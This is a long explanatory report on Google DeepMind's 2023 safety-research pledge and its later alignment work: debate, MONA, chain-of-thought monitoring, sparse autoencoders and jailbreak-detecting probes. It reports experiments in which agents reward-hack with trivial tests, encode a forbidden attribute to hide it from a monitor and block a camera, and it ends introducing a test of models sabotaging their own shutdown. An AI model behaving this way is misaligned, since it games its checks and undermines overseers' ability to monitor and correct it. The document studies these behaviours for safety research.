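# Google DeepMind's 2023 pledge to prioritise research on AI risks

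## What the October 2023 document promised

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. On 27 October 2023, five days before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it published its safety policies at the British government's request. It set out its research on the dangers of AI in a section of fewer than 500 words, headed "Priority Research and Investment on Societal, Safety and Security Risks". That section was the closest Google DeepMind came, at the time of the summit, to a research pledge of its own.

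### The request and the government's list

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, asked the leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. Six companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) had done so by 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's index page also links to a policy from Inflection, a smaller developer, which is why some accounts count seven.

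The index page lists nine areas, including research on AI risks, the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the labelling of AI-generated material. Google DeepMind mentions seven areas in its opening line, but its response covers all nine and adds a long section on AI's potential benefits.

The yardstick for the answers came out on the same day. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is a list of good practice for companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or beyond the most capable of their time. Officials told readers not to treat it as policy that companies had to enact, and called it a potential menu. Under research it has four entries:

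- Conduct research to advance AI safety, in ten areas: interpretability, evaluation, robustness, alignment, bias, privacy, hallucination (a model's tendency to state falsehoods), cybersecurity, crime and other social harms.
- Build tools that defend against harms from the company's own systems, and have them ready by the time of release. Officials added that it may be important to delay a release until the tools exist.
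- Study the effects on society together with outside researchers, and do not refuse them access because they have been critical or might be.
- Publish the results, except where publication could cause harm.

The first entry is very easy to satisfy. The other three are more binding, because an outsider can check whether a defensive tool was released before the model, or whether a known critic got access.

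### What Google DeepMind wrote

Google DeepMind opened the research section of its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) by stating that "a number of teams" worked full time on ethics, safety and governance research, without saying how many. One team worked on making AI systems robust and verifiable, and its priorities included watermarking, privacy, and robustness and failure analysis. Watermarking hides a signal in an image, text or recording so that a detector can later identify it as AI-made. Google had launched a test version of its image watermark, SynthID, in August 2023 for cloud customers using one of its image models, so most of the remaining work was on text and audio. On privacy, the team was auditing how much private data leaks out of models and working on private fine-tuning, which adapts a model to new data while protecting the people in that data. Robustness and failure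 analysis is the study of how systems break, including those that people's safety depends on.

The October 2023 document had one sentence, of about thirty words, on research into "more advanced systems". Google DeepMind said it had teams working to understand and reduce the risks of such systems and to align them to human interests, in areas "such as interpretability and causality". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and causality is the study of cause and effect. The company gave no method or goal for either area. Little of the content of its long 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence appears in the 2023 document.

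Far more of the text was about social harms. Google DeepMind described sociotechnical research, which studies the harms that arise when people and institutions use AI, as well as those visible in the model alone. It cited a survey of the risks of language models that its researchers had published months before chatbots became widely available, and a new report on how to evaluate models at three levels: what the model can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects wider systems. It also listed "other priorities": more representative and inclusive AI systems, value alignment, the risks of persuasion, manipulation and anthropomorphisation (people treating a machine as if it were a person), and a broader set of dangerous-capability evaluations.

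A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm. Elsewhere in the document, the company named four domains for these tests, which it was still "scoping": biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. It also wrote that research informed the decisions of its Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of senior leaders who recommend whether a model should go ahead. Outsiders would need to see the council's decisions to check whether research influenced them.

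The document pointed researchers at think tanks and universities to a $20 million Google fund, part of the company's Digital Futures Project. Google had announced the fund that summer, so it was not new money for the summit, and the example research questions concern global security, jobs and governance, not technical alignment. The document also offered outside researchers access to one leading model, which the company did not name. A later agreement, the UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, makes a firmer commitment on access by giving the UK's AI Security Institute priority technical access to the company's frontier models.

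The table groups Google DeepMind's statements into work it described as under way, aims it listed as priorities, and funding. The last column gives the evidence an outsider would need to check each one.

| Item | Status in October 2023 | What would show it was done |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Existing work | Watermarks in released image, text and audio products, with detection rates after editing |
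| Privacy | Existing work | Published leakage audits of released models |
| Robustness and failure analysis | Existing work | Attack success rates that fall from one model to the next |
| Interpretability and causality | Existing work | Published methods, and a case where one changed a decision about a model |
| Value alignment | Stated intention | Training or oversight methods in use on released models, with results |
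| Persuasion, manipulation, anthropomorphisation | Stated intention | Experiments with human participants, and tests that recur for each new model |
| Representative and inclusive systems | Stated intention | Changes to data or design that trace back to the groups consulted |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Stated intention, with early work under way | Test results for each frontier model in all four domains |
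| Digital Futures fund | Money ($20 million, from Google) | A list of grants, with amounts and topics |
| Model access for selected researchers | Existing work | The model's name, the number of researchers, and findings they were free to publish |

The research section covers the government's ten research areas well, but it doesn't treat hallucination or crime as separate topics, and it includes cybersecurity only as part of the dangerous-capability tests. On the government's fourth practice, Google DeepMind cited papers it had already published but didn't promise to keep publishing.

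More importantly, the research section gives no headcount, budget for the company's own research, share of computing power or deadline. The only sum it mentions is the $20 million that Google was giving to other people. The company also did not rank its priorities.

The document is a pledge only in the loose sense that a company publicly told a government what it considered important, and anyone can later ask what became of each item. Very little of the text is a promise that the company could be caught breaking. The word "commit" does not appear in the research section, and "will" appears once, for the grants that the fund was going to make. The closest thing to a promise about research is in another part of the document, where the company wrote of its evaluation staff that it had built "and will maintain a world-class team". Google DeepMind described the document as a snapshot of some of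 its priorities.

### The White House commitment and the ratings

Google had used stronger language three months earlier, in July 2023, when it and six other companies agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the seventh commitment, the companies agreed to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", with bias, discrimination and privacy as the named examples. Under it they also "commit generally" to advancing AI safety research, empowering trust and safety teams and protecting children, among other things. The first commitment, on testing, includes a promise to advance research on interpretability and on robustness against misuse. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

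The British request built on these promises. Six of the nine areas on the UK list, including research, restate what the companies had agreed to in July, and Google DeepMind referred to the White House commitments in its answer. That answer has a fair amount of content but isn't worded as a promise, unlike the White House text, which has hardly any content.

The looseness of the American wording became clear when researchers tried to score it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked 16 companies against what each had itself made public by the end of 2024. Google was the only company to score 100% on research into societal risks, where the average was 55%. Across all eight commitments it scored 77%, behind OpenAI at 83% and Anthropic at 80%.

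The perfect mark is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on four indicators, one of which is just whether the company advances AI safety research. The scorers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also acted against the commitment. They singled out this commitment as the clearest case of vague wording and questioned whether promises this general mean anything. They also noted that the White House had set up no way to monitor whether companies followed through.

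In autumn 2023, 15 researchers marked six companies' answers against 42 practices from the British government's list for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. An answer scored two points if it met the practice, one for "maybe" and none if it failed. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, gave Google DeepMind 75%, level with Microsoft. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Google DeepMind lost most of its points because it had not yet published a policy on what it would do as its models became more dangerous.

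The document lost few marks on research. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected the government had written too broadly. Even Meta, in last place, did well under the research heading. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the research section from the 75%, which is a mark for the whole document.

A forum writer with the handle So8res posted a harsher assessment, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), on the eve of the summit. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's automatic summary, the post ranks Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies highest, for taking the risks more seriously, and DeepMind's well below them.

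### Would firmer commitments have held?

Rohin Shah thinks it would be a mistake to respond by asking for firmer promises. Shah leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, its main group for technical work on existential risk from AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive tasks.) He argued this on the 80,000 Hours podcast with Rob Wiblin, speaking for himself and not for Google. Wiblin recorded the interview on 4 December 2025, and the directory Play Podcasts lists its release date as 2 June 2026.

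A commitment, as Shah uses the word, binds a company to a specific action even if it later changes its mind. His first objection is that research moves too fast for this, so a company could be stuck with an idea that researchers have since turned against. Two or three years before the interview, he said, people liked the idea of adding more text about alignment to pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, because a model that had read the alignment literature would be better at helping with alignment research. Opinion has since almost reversed, and researchers would now rather filter such text out. The text might teach a model the persona of a malicious AI, and it would give a misaligned model a detailed account of the safeguards it would have to evade.

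The pretraining data example illustrates a bad kind of commitment, one to a particular method. Google DeepMind could instead have promised in 2023 to spend a fixed share of its computing power on alignment, or to keep its safety teams above a certain size. It could have kept either promise after the reversal over pretraining data, since the same people could have moved from adding the data to filtering it out. The research section includes neither figure.

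Shah's second objection does apply to such promises. He argued that a company that wants to get out of a commitment will simply do so. He pointed to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. The first version used the word "commit" heavily, and later versions weakened much of that language, a change Shah approves of. After the recording, Anthropic issued a third version that mostly dropped the term, as Wiblin noted in an insert. The headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that other companies have also weakened their commitments.

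Shah looks right on the facts. But when Anthropic retreated, it gave its reasons, and anyone could compare the versions to see what it had removed. Nobody could check Google DeepMind's research section that way, because no sentence in the document would have become false if the company had stopped all work on anthropomorphisation in 2024. Anthropic's promise was weak, since the company could drop it with some damage to its reputation, but it was still stronger than one Google DeepMind could drop without anybody noticing.

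Shah draws the opposite lesson from Google's reticence. Critics called the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the 2024 policy that links levels of dangerous capability to safeguards, weak and unambitious, and complained that it never used the word "commit". Shah thinks it gave the public a more accurate picture of what Google was going to do. He said Google is "very paranoid about commitments" and checks whether it can keep doing something before saying so publicly, which makes its statements easier to trust than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. He is well placed to know how Google vets its statements, though he also works for the company, and a company that promises little can keep its promises more easily. Both rivals outperformed Google in the White House scores, which therefore don't support his view, but Wang and colleagues measured public evidence of action, which is not quite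 the same as keeping promises.

Wiblin argued that commitments protect a company against its own later temptations and let rivals know what to expect, which might ease a race between them. They also give outsiders something to campaign for, because nobody can hold a company to doing the right thing, "whatever that turns out to be". People outside the company have no particular reason to trust Shah's colleagues to act well when the time comes, even if Shah does. Wiblin then asked about commitments less likely to become outdated, such as giving access to any auditor who meets reasonable requirements. Shah agreed that these were better but was still worried, because results from tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are dangerous in themselves and many outside evaluators have weaker security than Google.

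Shah would prefer expert auditors with enough time and access to learn how a company really works, who then publish a report, probably with redactions. Wiblin compared this to the way central banks supervise commercial banks, and Shah said that was almost exactly the model he wanted. Failing that, he would like detailed scorecards. His favourite is AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman, who also co-wrote the Leverhulme review.

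Central banks, however, have legal authority. Without a law, an AI auditor has access only as long as the company agrees, which amounts to a commitment that the company can likewise abandon. People inside the company who might insist on access can also be overruled. Shah described his team's role as advisory, with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, making the final decision if he disagrees with its recommendation.

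## The 2025 safety plan and the alignment research

By October 2024, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team had spent a year and a half on three big bets: amplified oversight, which uses AI to help a weaker judge supervise a stronger system; tests for dangerous capabilities; and interpretability. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), who led the company's alignment research, acknowledged in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that these did "not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk". They wrote that even perfect oversight during training might not be enough, because a model can behave differently in situations its training never covered.

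Google DeepMind was already revising its approach, and *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) announced the result on 2 April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) devotes 145 pages to a subject that the October 2023 document covered in one sentence. Shah, Irpan and colleagues call it a research agenda and expect it to change. When Wiblin asked Shah on the 80,000 Hours podcast what the plan was "committing" the company to, Shah changed the word to "planning".

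### What the plan covers

The plan is about severe harm, meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. It sorts the ways this could happen into four areas:

- Misuse: a user deliberately gets the system to do harm, for example by having it help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. It might give answers that stand up to human checking but that it knows are wrong.
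- Mistakes: the system does harm without realising it. An agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.
- Structural risks: many people, organisations and AI systems interact badly, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing and releasing a system in stages, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. Structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which one company can't supply. This scope is fair for a technical paper, but it leaves out a lot. Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important". Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and one of the paper's 30 authors, said in the Axios article *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* that the technology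 "can and should be regulated".

The plan assumes that AI will keep advancing by roughly the current methods, that nothing will stop it at the human level, and that powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. It also assumes that AI may speed up AI research and that progress will be approximately continuous. Because 2030 is so close, the team prefers safety measures that developers could quickly add to today's training methods over theoretical work that might offer stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time.

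The plan depends most on the continuity assumption, which is that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with the computing power, data and research effort put into them, though not necessarily with time. If AI systems took over AI research and did ten years of work in one, capabilities could leap within that year without contradicting the assumption. If the assumption is correct, the company can test its safety methods on each generation of models and fix them before the next, without having to prepare for arbitrarily capable systems.

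As evidence, Shah and colleagues cite benchmark scores and the rarity of large jumps in the history of technology. One study they cite could predict scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points when computing power grew tenfold, though that is still a wide margin if the benchmark measures something dangerous. On individual tasks, they found only a few cases of a model going from guessing to over 90% in one step, and those steps involved roughly ten times the computing power or more.

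The plan relies on the company's Frontier Safety Framework to address misuse, and on two layers of defence to address misalignment. The first layer is to train the model well, by getting a reliable signal of which outputs are good, training on that signal, and looking for unusual situations in which the model would still go wrong. The second limits the damage if training fails, by restricting what the model can reach and monitoring what it does.

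### The objections

In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the AI safety blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Google for publishing a plan at all and for stating its assumptions. He called one of them, that AI progress will be continuous, "scary as all hell". He thought GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like jumps from outside. He wants Google to have at least a rough plan for a sudden jump, including who inside the company may raise the alarm and what happens next.

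His better argument is that smooth growth in ability need not bring smooth changes in behaviour. Once a model is good enough for a new strategy to work, it may switch to that strategy abruptly. Shah accepts much of this. He told Wiblin that an unexpected leap in capability was unlikely, but that how "evil" a model is could change significantly from one model to the next, because small changes late in training can have big effects. Continuity is therefore much more useful for forecasting what the company's next model will be able to do than what it will be inclined to do, which is the concern of alignment.

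Mowshowitz also objected that amplified oversight is a way to detect misalignment, not to align a model. Developers would train the model until they could no longer detect bad behaviour, then hope it had learned to be good rather than just appear good. The plan's answer is to train on a much wider range of situations, especially those that cause failures, but nobody knows how wide that range needs to be.

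Nolan (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, said AGI was too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". Google replied that its approach works for more than one definition. The plan defines AGI as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but its safety methods depend little on exactly where that line falls. Khlaaf's objection applies more strongly to the 2030 date. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the effort admirable but said that "much more is needed", because companies are far closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, commended the company's honesty about misalignment and was perplexed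 that such warnings from the industry attract so little attention.

Shah defended the plan's limited horizon in the podcast interview, though he was not replying to these critics. He said the team usually looks three months to five years ahead, and that it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have found every problem that superintelligence might bring. If the team foresaw a problem it was not ready for, the company could slow down, pause or talk to governments.

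This is sensible up to a point, but a horizon of months and years fits badly with a continuity assumption that sets no limit on how fast AI progresses in calendar time. If automated research produced several generations of models in three months, the team would have to plan for all of them to stay three months ahead. Shah expects the same AI labour to speed up safety research too, provided the company is willing to devote the computing power to it.

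### Debate before a weaker judge

Suppose an AI system writes a contract several thousand pages long. Even an expert lawyer would need a long time to check it, but if a second AI pointed to a flaw in a few lines, the lawyer could judge those lines quickly. In debate, a method that builds on this idea, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers or attack each other's work, and a weaker judge decides who is right.

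Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 and used the theory of computation to support it. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which researchers believe extends far beyond what the judge could solve alone. The judge follows only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, while the debaters have to consider the rest. For debate to work in practice, refuting a lie must be easier than getting away with one.

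In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with language models as both debaters and judges. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images, and reduced each question to two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judge was either the same model or a weaker one (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 or the small Gemma 7B). The study used about 5 million model calls. The researchers compared debate with the judge answering alone and with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

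Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is easy to beat, since the consultant often argues for the wrong answer. The comparison still has some practical interest, because *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the situation of anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer.

Debate did less well when compared with the judge working alone. In the reading tasks, where only the debaters could see the article, debate helped, but less than letting the judge read the article. In the other tasks it helped slightly or not at all. The most encouraging result came when the models could choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally well whether it was right or wrong. When the model faced an opponent, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers and did only slightly worse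 on the right ones.

Shah and colleagues were blunter in their October 2024 post, writing that these experiments had found only limited evidence that stronger debaters make judges much more accurate. Debate depends on stronger debaters having this effect in the long run. They attributed the result to the judges, because the arguments seemed good, and planned to train better judges first and then the debaters. The models are now long out of date and had not been trained to debate, so the experiments can't show whether debate works today.

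Mowshowitz suggested a test in which people who can't code judge code with help from AI. The 2025 plan cites a 2024 study that had already tried something similar. People with no coding experience judged debates about code, and the results were mostly negative. The plan also cites a study in which training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

The theory also has a gap, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a simple question into, for example, 100 difficult claims, one of them false, without either side knowing which. An honest opponent who has to attack one claim will usually pick the wrong one. The team's 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, instead lets the opponent assign a probability to every claim. If the opponent gives each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, the chance that all of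 them are true is only 37%. The dishonest debater then has to say which probability is unreasonable, and can't, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say only that this "makes progress" on the problem.

Most of the oversight group's effort now goes into debate experiments, which it had not published as of July 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether training the judges and debaters closed the gaps the team found in 2024. The group has published a study of people checking facts in AI output. Seeing evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot, but also seeing the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy.

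### Removing the motive to cheat

Debate is meant to make the overseer good enough to catch bad behaviour, while MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval") is meant to work even when the overseer can't catch it. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model takes more than one step to earn a high training score in a way the designers did not intend.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that writes tests for a program and then the program itself. The agent earns one reward for valid, correct tests and another for code that passes them, but neither reward depends on how much the tests cover. The agent can therefore write correct but trivial tests and pass them with bad code.

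Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, encourages this. It favours the action with the highest value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. MONA keeps only r₁ and adds an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The numbers below are invented and assume γ = 1.

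| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward for the tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected later reward for the code | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Total under ordinary training | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Overseer's forecast of usefulness | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Total under MONA | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent towards easy tests because they make the second step easier. Under MONA, the later reward isn't used to train the agent's choice of tests. The overseer only has to notice that the easy tests don't look very useful, even without spotting the trick.

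In the experiment on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which used ten training runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA agents earned less during training but wrote much better code. In a second experiment, an agent decided on loan applications. The applicant's nationality helped to predict the right decision, but a monitor checked the agent's notes for mentions of it. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality from the monitor in coded form, but with MONA it did not. In a third experiment, set in a simple grid world, ordinary agents learned to block a camera so that they could score twice.

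All three settings were built to contain a two-part hack, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would matter in a real product. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering the user, and an agent can still try to fool the overseer about its current step. Multi-step hacks can return if the overseer bases its approval on actual outcomes.

MONA's drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer forecasting the move's value would have rated it poorly. For this reason Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks were limited. By that December Shah thought companies might plausibly need it already, if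 multi-step hacking became a big problem. He also guessed, though the paper did not test this, that MONA could improve current models because step-by-step feedback shows a model which of its actions were good, but it would take much more human input.

MONA also draws on the causality research that Google DeepMind named in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues used causal diagrams of an agent's incentives to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The rest of the causal work is more theoretical. The team has developed algorithms to find which parts of a system behave like agents, and has proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, which researchers can recover from the agent's behaviour. The team hopes to turn this work into practical tools for working out what an AI system is trying to do.

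### Reading the chain of thought

The team relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, and the loan experiment is a warning about that method. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, information passes through a fixed stack of layers and can return to an earlier layer only if the model writes text and reads it back in. This limits how many steps of reasoning the model can do without writing them down, a quantity the team calls "opaque serial depth". For a task that needs more steps, the model has to use its written text as working memory.

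Shah expects this limit to last for economic reasons. AI chips are fast because they do a huge number of calculations at once, so training is cheapest when few calculations have to wait for others to finish.

The argument shows that the information must be in the text, but not that people can understand it. For that, Shah relies on the fact that models learn to reason from human writing in pretraining. He thinks the reinforcement learning that follows is too weak to create a new private language any time soon, though he admits that no theorem rules this out.

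Mowshowitz doubted that written reasoning was reliable enough for this, since research had shown that models often misreport how they reached an answer. Shah and Farquhar reply that this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. They tested this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, whose title states the result. That answers the objection for dangers that involve long and difficult planning, but a harmful act that took little thought could still leave no trace in the written reasoning.

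Chain-of-thought monitoring could stop being useful for several reasons. Developers could let models feed strings of numbers back into themselves instead of words. Shah said that early attempts often performed worse than ordinary text, because models reason best in the language they learned from, but that enough training might change this. New designs could also allow more hidden steps, so the team has examined one of them, DiffusionGemma. If developers punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to hide the thought and keep the behaviour, as the loan agent did. The 2025 plan therefore warns against using a monitor as a training signal. In December 2025 Shah's median guess was that monitoring would stay useful for another four or five years.

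### The move to current models

For years the team did little work on aligning Gemini, Google's main family of models. It preferred methods that it thought could scale to superintelligence, and it believed that Gemini's current problems were time-consuming and revealed little about future risks. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar announced that this had changed. In a newer line of work called "Deep Alignment", the team picks projects likely to carry over to future systems and works with the Gemini teams to apply them to the released models.

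They gave three reasons. Today's models are probably similar enough to those that will substantially speed up AI research for progress to carry over. Choices made now may also shape later models, as has happened with readable reasoning. If progress is very fast, a near-future Gemini model could be doing the AI research itself, so it has to be aligned.

Seven months earlier, Shah had told Wiblin that success in aligning current systems was not much evidence about the problems that worried him, such as supervising a model whose arguments people can't follow. The two views are compatible if the aim is now to align the first AI systems that do research and have them help with later systems. But that aim makes the plan depend more on those models being trustworthy, and the team has not published the debate research that might help people check their work.

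The new group's studies look at post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. One found that Gemini's safety properties come mainly from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. A companion study examines why simple filters for removing bad examples fail.

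## Research on interpretability, dangerous capabilities and social harm

In October 2023, Google DeepMind named only two areas of alignment research, interpretability and causality. Its interpretability researchers were then trying to trace single behaviours through a model's internal parts. In one study, they worked out how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, selects the matching letter after identifying the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Shah and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that another study, on how models recall facts, had fallen short of its goal. By then the team had put most of its hopes in a different tool, the sparse autoencoder.

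### Sparse autoencoders

A language model converts each token it reads (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers called activations. It is hard to tell which patterns in those lists mean anything. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe each list as a mixture of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches an idea people can recognise.

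Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used a design that works in four steps:

1. Take the activations x from one point in the model.
2. Multiply x by a table of learned weights and add a learned constant, which gives every feature in the dictionary a score. The dictionaries hold from about 16,000 to a million features, far more than there are numbers in x.
3. Compare each score with that feature's own threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.9 stays at 0.9 and a score of 0.3 becomes zero. Only a few features survive.
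4. Add up the patterns of the surviving features, each multiplied by its score, plus another constant. The result, x̂, is a reconstruction of x.

Training minimises the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second term, f(x) is the list of scores after step 3, ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of scores that aren't zero, and λ is the amount each active feature adds to the loss. Suppose 20 features leave an error of 5 and 60 features leave an error of 3. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 7 and 9, so training favours the shorter description. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 5.2 and 3.6, so training favours the more accurate one.

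Researchers can then read the passages that activate a feature and try to name it. They can also turn a feature up and see how the model's behaviour changes. The announcement of a later release, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives the example of a model that normally denies having preferences. When researchers switch on its "pirate" features, it says its favourite activity is plundering.

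The first Gemma Scope, released in August 2024, contained more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, though many of the features probably overlap. It covered every layer of two small open Google models and a few layers of a larger one. Training it took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and about 20 million gigabytes of stored activations. Few university groups could have afforded that, so the release helped outside researchers. But Lieberum and colleagues warned that researchers had no agreed way to measure an autoencoder's quality. A low loss means that the reconstruction is accurate and uses few features, which doesn't guarantee that those features are the ones the model uses.

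### The practical tests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders capture a model's concepts, they should help with some task that people care about for other reasons. To test this, they chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's request, including requests that use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

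The team compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, a simple method that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a single score. They expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe instead did better on the unfamiliar examples, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

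The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the most useful for telling the two kinds of request apart, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers cleaned up the data, which also stopped the linear probe from learning the same shortcut. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could catch such errors too. They also tried autoencoders where data was scarce, unbalanced, badly labelled or different from the training set, and found no consistent gain from adding them to ordinary methods.

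Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the harmful-intent test did not measure what the team thought it did. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe, because the test measured whether detectors work better when they depend on only a few concepts. The team replied that this experiment was only one reason it had changed its mind. It said that several other applications had failed, the successes looked contrived, and the features had known defects.

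Marks has a point about the single test, but later evidence supports the team. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew in advance, so it needed no detection task. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the true features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real models may differ from artificial data, but Lieberum and colleagues' measurements could not have ruled out this failure.

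In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority and had moved most of its effort elsewhere. It still used autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2, which was released that December and covers the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. The change is also decent evidence for Shah's view that companies should not bind themselves to particular methods, because a 2023 promise to keep funding sparse autoencoders would have committed the company to work that its own team later considered a lower priority.

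### Probes and investigations

The linear probe that won the contest later became part of a product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every request instead can double the cost of running the service. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the second model because it reuses activations Gemini has already computed.

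Long inputs were the main difficulty. If a probe averages its scores over a whole document, ten suspicious tokens among 100,000 harmless ones barely change the result. One of the new designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini. The combination made fewer errors than either method did alone, although the margins of error were wide.

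Google now uses such probes in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness, which is that the probes do little to stop an attacker who keeps adjusting a prompt until it gets through. It is also debatable whether this use of probes counts as interpretability. Marks excludes probes that work only as classifiers, and such a probe can indeed flag a request as an attack without anyone learning how Gemini represents attacks.

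The team's other new line of work, which it calls model forensics, does aim to explain individual cases of suspicious behaviour. Researchers try to establish whether the model had a bad motive. The best-known case began with Palisade Research, which had reported that some models sabotage their own shutdown. In its test, a model works through a series of maths problems and learns partway through that asking for the next one will shut it down.

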